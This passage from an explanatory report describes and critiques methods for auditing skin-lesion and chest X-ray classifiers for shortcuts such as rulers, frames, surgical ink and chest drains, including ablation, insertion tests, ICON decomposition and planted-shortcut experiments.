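The directional derivative describes the effect of a very small step, but adding a ruler to an image is a large change. The class score may rise at first and then level off, or rise without exceeding the scores of other classes.

### Switching a component off

A more direct check is to change the component and see how the predictions change. The auditor sets its activation to zero, or to its average on images without the artifact, and runs the rest of the network as usual. The average is usually safer, since the later layers may rarely have received a zero from that component in training. For the stamped envelope, switching off the stamp component lowers the score from 2.3 to 0.8, which is below the threshold of 2, so the model no longer labels the image "carton".

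The check can miss a shortcut when several components encode the same artifact, and Dreyer and colleagues note that neurons can be redundant in this way. If the carton model had two stamp components, each with a weight of 1.5, the envelope would score 3.8. Switching off either one would leave a score of 2.3 and the answer would still be "carton", so the auditor would have to switch off both to detect the shortcut.

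This test can also give false alarms. Switching off a polysemantic component removes everything it responds to, so a change in the predictions may have nothing to do with the artifact. Switching off a few other components with similar activations provides a useful comparison.

To deal with redundancy, an auditor can remove a whole direction from the layer:

a′ = a − (v·a) v.

This sets the value along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The result can mislead if v represents the wrong concept. In the melanoma example, the "ruler" direction is really the direction for melanoma, so removing it would ruin the diagnoses and make the model seem to depend on rulers. Projection may also leave some of the concept behind. When Klein projected an unwanted attribute out of the activations before training a probe, the probe became less sensitive to that attribute but still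 responded to it.

If the predictions stay the same after the auditor has thoroughly removed the concept, that is good evidence that the model does not need it. *ICON decomposition* cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property that a probe could detect often left a model's predictions unchanged.

### The insertion test

The strongest of these checks changes the image itself and needs no access to the model's components. The auditor takes n images that lack the artifact and that the model does not assign to the suspected class t, and adds the artifact to each. If x̃_i is image i with the artifact added and c(x̃_i) is the model's answer, the result is

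insertion rate = (1/n) Σ_i 1[c(x̃_i) = t],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A rate of 0.2 means that the artifact changed a fifth of the answers to the suspected class.

*Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) describes a similar test on 884 skin lesions. Adding a black frame, like the dark border in some skin photographs, changed the prediction scores greatly and tended to push them towards "malignant", although the lesion looked the same. Adding a ruler or a red circle had little effect on average.

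*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023) tested three networks with several frames and rulers and counted every prediction that changed, in either direction.

| Network | Predictions changed by a frame | Of these, benign to malignant | Predictions changed by a ruler | Of these, malignant to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 99% | 1.9% | 79% |
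| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 95% | 2.3% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 66.6% | 100% | 2.5% | 93% |

The three networks had similar F1 scores on the unaltered images, between 87% and 89%, so ordinary testing would not have shown how differently they respond to frames. The direction of the change makes sense because, among the images that the researchers labelled by hand, frames appeared in 26% of the malignant ones and only 5% of the benign ones.

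The ruler result is harder to explain. Rulers were also more common in malignant images (29% against 21%), yet adding one mostly changed the answer to "benign". The test doesn't show why. The pasted rulers may have covered part of the lesion, or resembled a type of ruler that is more common in benign images.

The result depends heavily on which example of the artifact the auditor pastes. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) inserted five different frames into 7,530 test images. On average, a frame changed 129 predictions of a network trained on real images, but the standard deviation between frames was 119. Thin frames usually changed predictions from malignant to benign and large frames did the opposite, so an auditor who tried only one frame could have concluded that frames shift predictions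 in either direction.

The same experiment shows why rates should be calculated separately for each class. Of the changed predictions, 104 went from benign to malignant and only 24 from malignant to benign. But the test set contained far more benign images, so these were 1.6% of the benign images and 2.4% of the malignant ones.

An unrealistic insertion can cause a false alarm if the model reacts to a hard edge, an odd colour or a hidden lesion. It can also cause a miss if the pasted object looks too different from the artifacts in the training data. Mikołajczyk and colleagues made their rulers and hairs more realistic by cutting them out of real skin photographs. The auditor should also paste something harmless of the same size in the same place, as a control. When researchers swapped laterality markers in the COVID-19 study, they used random patches as the control.

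### Changes that nobody can paste

A scanner affects the whole image, so there is no object to cut out and insert. Auditors often change the brightness, contrast or sharpness instead, but this may be a poor substitute for a real change of scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a chest X-ray as if a different manufacturer's scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They then tested 18 pneumonia classifiers, each trained on images from only one of two manufacturers.

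Performance changes on the redrawn images correlated at 0.93 with the changes on real images from the other manufacturer. Sharpening, the best of the simple edits, had a correlation of 0.30. The simple edits consistently underestimated large drops in performance on the real images.

The method was less accurate on mammograms, with a correlation of 0.69, and it underestimated the drop for one scanner. It also requires training images from the new scanner, though they don't need diagnoses. The generator may change more than the auditor intended. For example, if scanner and disease are correlated in its training data, it could alter signs of disease along with the scanner's effect on the image.

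### Dividing a layer's variation among concepts

When hospital records list properties such as sex, age and scan date, an auditor can look for them in the model without editing any images. *ICON decomposition*, the August 2026 paper by Rane and colleagues, describes a way to do this that avoids most false alarms like the one about rulers. ICON measures how much of a layer's variation each property explains after accounting for the other listed properties and the outcome, which is the label the model is trained to predict.

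The auditor puts the layer's activations in a table H and the concepts and outcome in a table C, with one row per image in each. Partial least squares, a statistical method, then finds the weighted combinations of neurons, Hu, and of concepts, Cv, with the largest covariance, meaning that they vary together as much as possible. ICON subtracts what this pair accounts for, finds another, and stops when a new pair would add less than 1%.

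For each pair i, ICON then explains the neuron combination h_i by adding the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. A concept receives credit only for the variance that it explains beyond the concepts before it. If Δ_ik is this credit for concept k, and γ_i records how strongly each neuron follows h_i, the concept's share of the layer is

share_k = Σ_i ‖γ_i‖² Δ_ik / Var(H),

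and all the shares add up to one:

Σ_k share_k + unexplained share = 1.

In the melanoma example, the diagnosis matches the layer exactly, so it comes first and explains all the variation. The ruler therefore receives a share of zero, although on its own it would have explained 64% of the variation, with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions.

This rule can understate a real shortcut. Suppose the layer's signal is 0.55 × melanoma + 0.45 × ruler, with both coded as +1 or −1. The model uses rulers almost as much as the lesion. But melanoma has a slightly larger weight, so the rule assigns it all the variation the two have in common, and the ruler's share is only 8%. If rulers were equally common in both classes of the audit set, the ruler's share would be 40%. Balanced audit images are therefore useful for ICON too.

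### Tests of ICON with known answers

The researchers first used simulated images, because they could measure each concept's true importance by changing the concept and recording the effect on the layer. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images. They trained 90 models and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts per model. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the concepts' true and estimated shares of importance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

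In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22, meaning that it assigned about a fifth of the importance to the wrong concepts. The best of seven other methods had an error of 0.39. One layer earlier, the errors were 0.34 and 0.52. For the output, an older statistical method did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). ICON did better in the inner layers largely because it rejected irrelevant concepts that correlated with relevant ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, probes gave the irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON's estimates hardly changed.

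In the next test, the team added a microscope-lens artifact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs and trained a network on each version. ICON's estimate of the artifact's share in the output rose from about 0% to 43%. This is a share of only the variation explained by the listed artifacts and diagnoses. It also does not measure the harm to accuracy, which fell by 7 percentage points in the most affected network when the team removed the artifact from the test images.

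The team then examined the clean network, which was trained without the artifact, using audit sets in which the artifact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON assigned the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers for every set, while the probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%. For a timestamp that was absent from all the training data, ICON again stayed below 1%, while a TCAV-based score varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

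The early layers of the clean network encoded the microscope artifact, but the later layers filtered it out. In a network that had learned the shortcut, the artifact remained important right up to the output. The researchers therefore recommend applying ICON to several layers. They assumed that the clean network did not use the artifact, since it had never seen it. That is reasonable, but an unfamiliar object can still affect a model, and an insertion test on the clean network would have shown whether this one did.

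### Two brain-scan studies

In the two studies of brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, it was not known which concepts the networks used. In one, a network distinguished middle-aged and older people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variation in the network's output to sex, more than to any other concept. Once sex was accounted for, drinking explained almost no further variation. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it identified drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so it was unclear what the network had learned.

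The researchers then retrained the network on a similar number of people, chosen so that sex no longer predicted drinking. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so two thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared. This supports ICON's result, although the remaining 3.3 points could come from real effects of drinking or from another shortcut. Because retraining produces a new model, testing the original network on a sex-balanced group would have checked more directly what that network used.

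The other network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the network's output to actual age and less than 1% to the other concepts it highlighted. About 22% was left unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex and household income among the most important concepts after age.

To find out which method was right, the researchers took the top five concepts from each, eight in all because two appeared on both lists. For six of the eight, they could assemble a test group in which the concept no longer correlated with age. The network's average error changed by less than a month in all six cases, and no change was statistically significant.

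A more sensitive test checked whether each concept was still linked to the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It detected a link for ICON's top three concepts (scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking) but not for the three that only the probe had ranked highly. Blood pressure, which was on both lists, narrowly missed the significance threshold. The detected links were very weak, with ICON shares of 0.4% or less.

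### What ICON can miss

ICON assumes that a layer encodes each concept linearly, as a direction. If the encoding is more complicated, ICON counts part of the concept's influence in the unexplained share. The auditor also needs annotations for every concept. A few hundred images are usually enough, but ICON cannot assign a separate share to a shortcut that nobody has annotated.

A large unexplained share may mean the list is incomplete, but it does not identify what is missing. It may also reflect nonlinear encoding or legitimate features such as lesion shape. In the skin networks, about 80% or more of the variation in every hidden layer was unexplained, even in the clean network, so a large share does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

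ICON is used to analyze the model without changing anything, and the researchers recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. For a ruler, the test could involve inserting one into images. For sex or scan date, the model could be tested on a group in which that property no longer predicts the outcome.

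## Audits of skin and chest X-ray models

Dreyer and colleagues fully audited a melanoma classifier, from typed descriptions to an attempted repair. The classifier, a VGG-16 network, sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into "melanoma" and "other". The team trained it on photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images, and then searched the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output.

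### Rulers, plasters and red skin

Dermatologists check moles with the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving (a lesion that grows, bleeds or crusts). Dreyer and colleagues wrote several phrases for each letter, such as "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "larger than 6mm". They added phrases for harmless moles and other skin diseases, such as "smooth border" and "cherry angioma". Their list of spurious concepts had 23 phrases, mostly for things that earlier studies had reported, including hair, ink and dark corners. The list included five names for rulers, such as "ruler visible" and "size marker".

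Some medical and spurious entries are hard to tell apart. For example, "vascular blush" was on the medical list and "vascular skin" on the spurious list, although both suggest reddish skin. Whether a component that responds to redness counts as medical or spurious therefore depends on how well the image-text model separates two similar phrases, and on whether a dermatologist would agree with the division.

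Several neurons matched medical signs such as blue-white veil and irregular streaks, and others matched concepts on the spurious list. To find which class each neuron supported, the team computed the neuron's relevance on the test images and recorded the highest value for each class. The table shows three of the spurious matches, and its last column gives correlations that *ICON decomposition* reports for the same collection.

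| Neuron | Matching description | Class it supported | Correlation in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 | Measurement scale bar | Melanoma, slightly more than "other" | Rulers with melanoma, 0.18 |
| 508 | Blue plaster | "Other", strongly | – |
| 272 | Red skin | "Other", strongly | Red colour with ordinary moles, 0.22 |

The relevance scores for rulers and red skin have the same direction as the correlations, which makes it more plausible that the network learned these cues from the data. But the highest value can come from a single photograph, so it does not show how often a neuron determines a diagnosis.

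If a plaster raises the score for "other", the model could miss a melanoma next to a plaster. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because no melanoma in the test set had a plaster beside it or red skin around it.

### Pruning and retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned the 40 neurons, out of 512, that they had labelled with an artifact and left the rest of the network unchanged. In the second, they looked at the images that most activated those neurons, removed photographs with artifacts from the training data, and retrained the network while pasting handmade artifacts onto random images so that the artifacts did not predict the label.

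Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on test images without artifacts, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. An auditor who checked only these images would have concluded that pruning worked.

The team then inserted artifacts into clean test images. They cut rulers and plasters out of real photographs, using heatmaps for the artifact's concept activation vector to decide which pixels to copy. For red skin, they mixed every pixel with a fixed pink:

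new colour = 0.7 × old colour + 0.3 × (231, 128, 151),

where the three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive to the artifacts than the original. The red tint still reduced its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three artifacts.

Pruning most likely failed because of redundancy. Neurons that respond mainly to something else may also respond a little to redness, and many of them together can replace the ones the team removed. The search found neurons that clearly encode the artifacts, but it did not find everything through which the artifacts affect the output.

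However, the red-skin neuron supported "other", so a red tint should have made the network predict "other" more often. Instead, accuracy fell on non-melanoma images, which with only two classes means that the network predicted "melanoma" more often. This is possibly because the tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it. A brown pixel with the values (100, 60, 40) becomes (139, 80, 73), which is lighter and redder, and lesion colour is a legitimate sign of melanoma. The test may therefore have partly measured sensitivity to lesion colour, which pruning artifact neurons should not remove. Tinting only the surrounding skin would separate the two effects.

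The comparison may also be biased towards retraining, because the retrained network's training data included pasted artifacts, so inserted ones differed less from that data. Retraining is still the better-supported repair, but it takes more computation and produces a new network. Neuron 403 may no longer respond to rulers in that network, so the auditor has to run the search again.

### A search with 20,000 words

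An auditor can also search for far more words than anyone would think to list as possible shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the 20,000 most common English words plus a list of dermatology terms. They audited large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They studied the log-probability that the model assigns to the word "malignant" when asked about a skin lesion.

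For each word k, a joint image-text model measures how similar every audit image is to the word, which gives a list of numbers y_k. Visual Concept Ranking then looks for a direction w in the audited model's activations A that reproduces these numbers, by minimising

‖A w − y_k‖² + λ‖w‖².

The second term keeps the weights small, which is necessary because there are more activations than images. The word's sensitivity is the directional derivative of the output along w, averaged over the images. Nobody has to label any images. Going from 500 to 20,000 words added only about 8 seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds.

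With so many words, many would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Janizek and colleagues therefore divide the level by the number of words, which gives a threshold of 0.0000025. They repeat the analysis B times on random resamples of the audit images and test whether the average sensitivity m differs from zero:

t = m / (s / √B),

where s is the standard deviation between runs.

The lower threshold accounts for the number of words tested, but the formula treats the runs as independent evidence even though they all draw on the same images. Suppose m = 1 and s = 2. Since s already measures the uncertainty due to the choice of images, the sensitivity is only half a standard error from zero. But t rises from 2.5 with 25 runs to 10 with 400, without any new images. A word that passes this test may not have a dependable effect, so it is safer to treat the ranking as a list of leads. Janizek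 and colleagues describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses for people to check.

### Ink under the name of "tattoo"

The audit started from an odd result with commercial multimodal models. When researchers added solved examples to the prompt, the models became better at classifying lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin. The audit method requires a model's activations and gradients, which companies do not usually provide, so Janizek and colleagues looked for an open model that behaved the same way and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

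They ran the search separately for light and dark skin, with and without solved examples in the prompt. In every combination except light skin with solved examples, the words that most increased the malignancy score included "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae", a medical term for purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin. The images that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding.

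*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgical ink markings lowered the specificity of a certified network from 84.1% to 45.8%. With markings, the network raised a false alarm for more than half of the harmless lesions.

To test the lead, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of plain skin and added four purple dots at random places. The dots raised the malignancy score in the three combinations the search had picked out, but not for light skin with solved examples. This is stronger evidence than a single positive result because the search had also predicted where the dots would not raise the score.

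It is less certain that the model was responding to the ink itself. The pictures contained no lesion, so a dark purple dot may have looked like one. The researchers did not test dots of another colour as a control. They also measured the change in log-probability rather than the number of changed answers, so the size of the effect on real diagnoses is unknown.

A larger version of the model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower malignancy scores for images that matched "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The matching images showed faces, necks and scalps. Generated pictures of these body parts also received lower scores than pictures of plain skin, but these were different pictures, so they could differ in more than the body part.

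They also used this model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using about 10,000 words. One of the highest-ranking words was "wiring", and the images that matched it showed pacemaker leads and electrodes used to record the heartbeat. Such devices indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The researchers report no image edits for this cue, so the evidence that the model uses it is weaker than the evidence for ink.

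### Drawings with a known answer

Janizek and colleagues tested their method on simple drawings before applying it to medical images. They used eight pairs of features, such as red or green, square or circle, and left or right. For each pair, they trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B on 400 drawings labelled "positive" or "negative", and varied how strongly the features predicted the label. They defined a feature's true effect as the difference in the probability of "positive" between test drawings with and without it.

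The correlation between sensitivity and true effect was 0.53 over all eight pairs. It exceeded 0.6 for six pairs, but was not significantly positive for left/right or top/bottom. A typed search of this kind would therefore probably miss a cue like shoulder height in the COVID-19 X-rays.

The results for two of the six successful pairs depended on words that the team chose after looking at the top of the ranking, because the words they had expected to work were not significant. They used "loops" and "spots" for empty and filled shapes, and "bars" and "cube" for striped and solid ones. An auditor could not make this choice, since the team could tell that these were the right words because they had drawn the shapes themselves.

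The main comparison was with a correlational method, which checks whether the model's output rises with an image's similarity to a word, without examining the model's internals. If the audit images have a different bias from the training images, this method may report a cue that correlates with the label in the audit images but that the model doesn't use, just as a probe can detect rulers in a melanoma model that ignores them.

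To recreate this problem, the researchers trained models on drawings in which one feature appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones. They reversed the association in the audit images, so the feature appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. A second feature predicted the label perfectly in both sets. They tested ten models for each of six pairs, leaving out the two pairs about position.

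| Feature | Visual Concept Ranking: correct direction | Correlational method: correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed in the audit images | 92% | 18% |
| The same in both sets | 98% | 100% |

Guessing the direction would be right 50% of the time, so the correlational method did much worse than guessing on the reversed feature. This is expected, because the researchers chose the audit images to make it give wrong answers. The figures therefore show what can happen in a bad case, not the usual difference between the methods. When the training and audit images had similar associations, the correlational method was slightly more accurate. It is also the only one of the two that works when the auditor cannot access the model's internals.

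### Concept vectors in classifiers with known targets

Rahman and colleagues tested concept activation vectors on skin images by training classifiers for which they knew the correct audit result. Each classifier learned to detect one structure that dermatologists look for, such as a pigment network or visible blood vessels. The training images came in pairs that differed strongly in that structure but were similar in six others, so the classifier could not easily learn to detect one of the others instead.

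Concept activation vectors identified the right structure in 11 of 16 classifiers, failing for all four vision transformers and one ResNet-50. An alternative audit used a generative model to redraw skin images with more or less of each structure, and measured how the classifier's output changed. It identified the right structure in all 16 classifiers. The same network had labelled both the training pairs and the generator's training images, which could have made the two agree too easily. With labels from a second network, the generator-based audit still succeeded for all 12 classifiers the team could test.

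The researchers also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, which left it nothing real to learn. Its largest concept effect, measured with concept activation vectors, was still 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. This is a reason for caution about any ranking that compares sensitivities only with zero, as Visual Concept Ranking does. An auditor who can retrain the model could also train it one or more times on shuffled labels and check whether "tattoo" still ranks highly.

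The matched classifiers concerned clinical structures, which are subtler than a ruler or a plaster, so the score of 11 out of 16 may underestimate performance on visible artifacts. The right answer can also be hard to establish. In an earlier attempt, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on images with high and low scores for a blue-whitish veil. The two groups differed more in blood vessels than in the veil, and the generator-based audit identified blood vessels. This counted as a failure under the rule the researchers had set in advance, although the answer fitted the classifier's training data.

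### Chest drains and a language model as judge

In the audits of skin models, people looked through the matching images. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this, the AI judge mentioned earlier, in a chest X-ray experiment reported in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They took 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. An existing network, RAD-DINO, converted each image into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on these.

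On the test patients, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on equal numbers from all four groups reached 56.0%, barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The second figure is a reference for what removing the shortcut could achieve with this network and these data, but it is far from a standard for clinical use.

To find the shortcut, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Because drains and pneumothorax always occurred together in the training data, this step could not separate drain features from pneumothorax features. The language model had to separate them without drain labels or information on how each feature related to the diagnosis.

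Fel and colleagues compared a narrow prompt, in which they told the language model about the drains, with an open-ended one, in which they asked for any cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax.

| | Narrow prompt | Open-ended prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about the shortcut | Every pneumothorax case in training has a chest drain | Cues may be medical devices, borders, text, positioning or other findings |
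| Features kept, with a score of at least 8 out of 10 | 24 | 38 |
| Other things found | Mainly tubes and lines, as requested | Heart-monitor electrodes, text at the top edge, black padding at the bottom |

The open-ended prompt selected 18 of the features that the narrow prompt selected, or three quarters of them. If each prompt had selected its features at random from the 120, the expected overlap would be between seven and eight. The open-ended prompt did not mention drains, but it did mention medical devices, and drains are among the most conspicuous devices in a chest X-ray. It is unclear whether the other cues were real shortcuts, because the researchers did not test them one by one.

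To repair the classifier, the researchers used the selected features to sort X-rays by how strongly each showed the suspected cues. They derived up to eight directions in RAD-DINO's output from the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring X-rays, then trained the classifier with a penalty for depending on those directions. With both prompts, some versions of this repair matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by balanced training. Eight directions worked better than one, even when the researchers used real drain labels. Drains enter from either side and follow different paths, so a single direction probably does not cover them all.

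The numbers are less precise than they look because each test group had only 25 patients. Each patient accounts for 4 percentage points, so the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. Averaging over three training runs reduces the variation due to training, but not the uncertainty from testing so few patients. The result is consistent with a successful repair, but small improvements over balanced training mean little.

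The procedure also depended on drain labels more than the judge's instructions suggest. Fel and colleagues derived the directions from 600 X-rays balanced by drain and disease, and chose the strength of the repair by its worst-group accuracy on labelled validation patients. An earlier study of the same collection, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), also used drain labels to test pneumothorax models separately on cases with and without drains. A developer who had never thought of drains would not have these labels. The experiment by Fel and colleagues is therefore better evidence that a language model can recognise spurious features than that the whole repair can run unsupervised.

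### An attention head that looks at corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, claim to have found a shortcut that tests of a model's output cannot detect. They examined all 144 attention heads in a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs and found one that often focused on the top-left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals often print text. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it directed more than twice as much attention to that corner as to the centre. When the researchers erased the text and filled the gap with similar-looking tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in these 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

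This is fairly good evidence that the head responds to something in the corner, probably the printed text, but it does not show that a diagnosis depends on it. The researchers switched off the head in a version of the network that other developers had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images with high corner attention and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

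Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the information about the text must be spread over additional heads. Such redundancy is possible and would explain the result, as it may explain why pruning failed in the melanoma classifier. But the result would look the same if the classifier did not use the text at all. In the melanoma audit, inserting artifacts changed the predictions, which showed that the classifier used them. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had X-rays with the text erased, but they measured only attention on them. The obvious test would have been to run the diagnostic classifier on these images. Until someone does that, the head is worth investigating, but the existence of a shortcut remains unproven.

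### Suspected, visible and frequent

The successful audits found artifacts that people already knew about. Dreyer and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies, and Fel and colleagues built their dataset around drains. Auditors who use the list of 20,000 words can search without a suspicion, but they still need prior knowledge to interpret the results. The word "tattoo" led the researchers to a shortcut because they knew that dermatologists draw on skin before a biopsy. Someone without that knowledge might have checked for tattoos, found few or none, and dismissed the result.

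The need to suspect a particular shortcut in advance is the easiest of these conditions to relax. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes an audit of a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019 that began without a list or a typed query. The researchers clustered the heatmaps for melanoma images and found a group of outliers whose photographs showed the black circle that a microscope leaves around the lesion. A person still had to look at the cluster and recognise the circle.

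That was possible because the circle, like rulers, plasters, ink and drains, is easy to see in the handful of images that a person or a language model inspects for each component. Visibility alone is not enough, however, because the search failed on position in the benchmark with drawings, where position was just as visible as colour or shape.

How common an artifact must be for an audit to find it depends on the method. In the drain experiment, half of the training images contained a drain. Plasters and rulers are much rarer in ISIC 2019, where *ICON decomposition* counts 184 images with plasters and 260 with rulers, or 0.7% and 1.0% of the collection. Dreyer and colleagues searched with a test set one tenth the size of the collection, which would contain about 18 images with plasters and 26 with rulers if these were evenly spread. They used 20 images to describe each neuron, so the test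 set had only just enough examples for a neuron to show a clear theme.

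## Why a search can miss a shortcut that is there

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no shortcut or the search missed it. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell which, so researchers plant a shortcut in training and check whether the audit finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer in the auditor's position, who receives a finished model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

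### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

The researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and tell ten breeds of dog apart. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on children who had not reached puberty.

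Altering the images does not guarantee that a network learns the shortcut, so the team checked each network with what was effectively an insertion test. They classed a network as spurious if its insertion rate was above 0.85 for one of the three artifacts, and as normal if the rate was below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class.

This makes the correct audit result unusually clear. It also means the study covers only very strong shortcuts. A network that changed 30% of its answers because of a ruler would have a serious fault, but it would have fallen between the two groups.

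### What the concept tests detected

The study used TCAV, which scores how sensitive a class is to a concept's direction. For the hand X-rays, the team tested the three artifacts and six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists use to judge bone age. A radiologist annotated the images for these body parts, with 325 images per concept.

When the researchers tested directly for the tag or the stripes, they could tell from the scores that the networks relied on them. Testing directly for the blur did not detect it. The researchers then looked only at the scores for the six body parts, as an auditor who had never thought of a tag would. Those scores did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal networks, whichever artifact the spurious network had learned.

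The difference between the scores was not significant, though a larger test might have found a small shift. Still, TCAV tests each concept separately, so there is little reason to expect the score for "wrist" to reveal a tag. An auditor would also have no normal network to compare with.

TCAV at least avoided false alarms on the normal networks, whereas heatmaps did not. The team compared heatmaps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. For networks that relied on the blur, the heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the corresponding ideal map.

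### What people made of the scores

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. The table gives the median answers.

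| What participants saw besides the predictions | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, so they were inclined to recommend it. Concept scores alone lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who had both the concept scores and a warning rejected the model, with a median of 2. The warning alone did not help, since warned participants who saw only predictions still gave it a median of 4.

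The warning also made people with concept scores more cautious about the sound model, lowering their median for it from 4 to 3. A quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning. Professional auditors would probably read the scores better, but they would still have no score for a concept that nobody had tested.

### Longer lists since 2022

Auditors can now test far more concepts than Adebayo's team could with TCAV, which needs example images for every concept. A typed search needs only a phrase for each one, so the list can run to thousands. Auditors now also use sparse autoencoders and language models that inspect images. The 2022 results come from TCAV on a six-layer network and a ResNet-50, so they do not show how often a typed search misses a shortcut.

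Even a longer list omits something. The simplest remedy is to inspect relevant components that match no description, which is how the watermark was found in the "ox" audit. *Ensuring medical AI safety* also mentions unexpected labels as a promising place to look. A large unexplained share in ICON can indicate that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

This inspection has two limits. A person has to notice what the images have in common, which is easy if it is a watermark and hard if it is a slight change in contrast. A component that responds to both fur and watermarks may also match "fur" well enough that nobody looks at it again.

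### Artifacts that the audit images lack

A network can respond to an artifact only if the audit set contains it. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps on images without the tag. For three of the four methods, heatmaps of hand X-rays from networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 to those from normal networks, which the researchers classed as weak on their own scale. The heatmaps differed, but they could not show a tag that was not in the image, and heatmaps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

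Rare artifacts can be missing by chance. If a share p of all images contains the artifact, a random audit set of N images contains none with probability

(1 − p)^N.

Plasters appear in about 0.7% of the ISIC 2019 photographs, so a random set of 100 has about an even chance of containing none. A search that averages 20 images per component would need roughly 2,900 photographs to include 20 with plasters.

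Collecting more images does not help if they come from sources that lack the shortcut. Images from a hospital that never prints "MGH" on its X-rays cannot show that a model relies on those letters. The auditor should therefore ask for a sample of the training images, or at least images from the same sources, even if a separate set is better for measuring accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues also advise computing heatmaps and concept scores for the class that the artifact goes with, so an auditor who examines only "late puberty" may miss a tag that the model uses for "pre-puberty".

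### Compression and camera traces

Some artifacts are in every image, but people can rarely see them in an ordinary photograph. Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail, and the amount depends on the quality setting. Resizing and sharpening also leave traces in the pixels, as do the camera model, aperture, exposure time and focal length.

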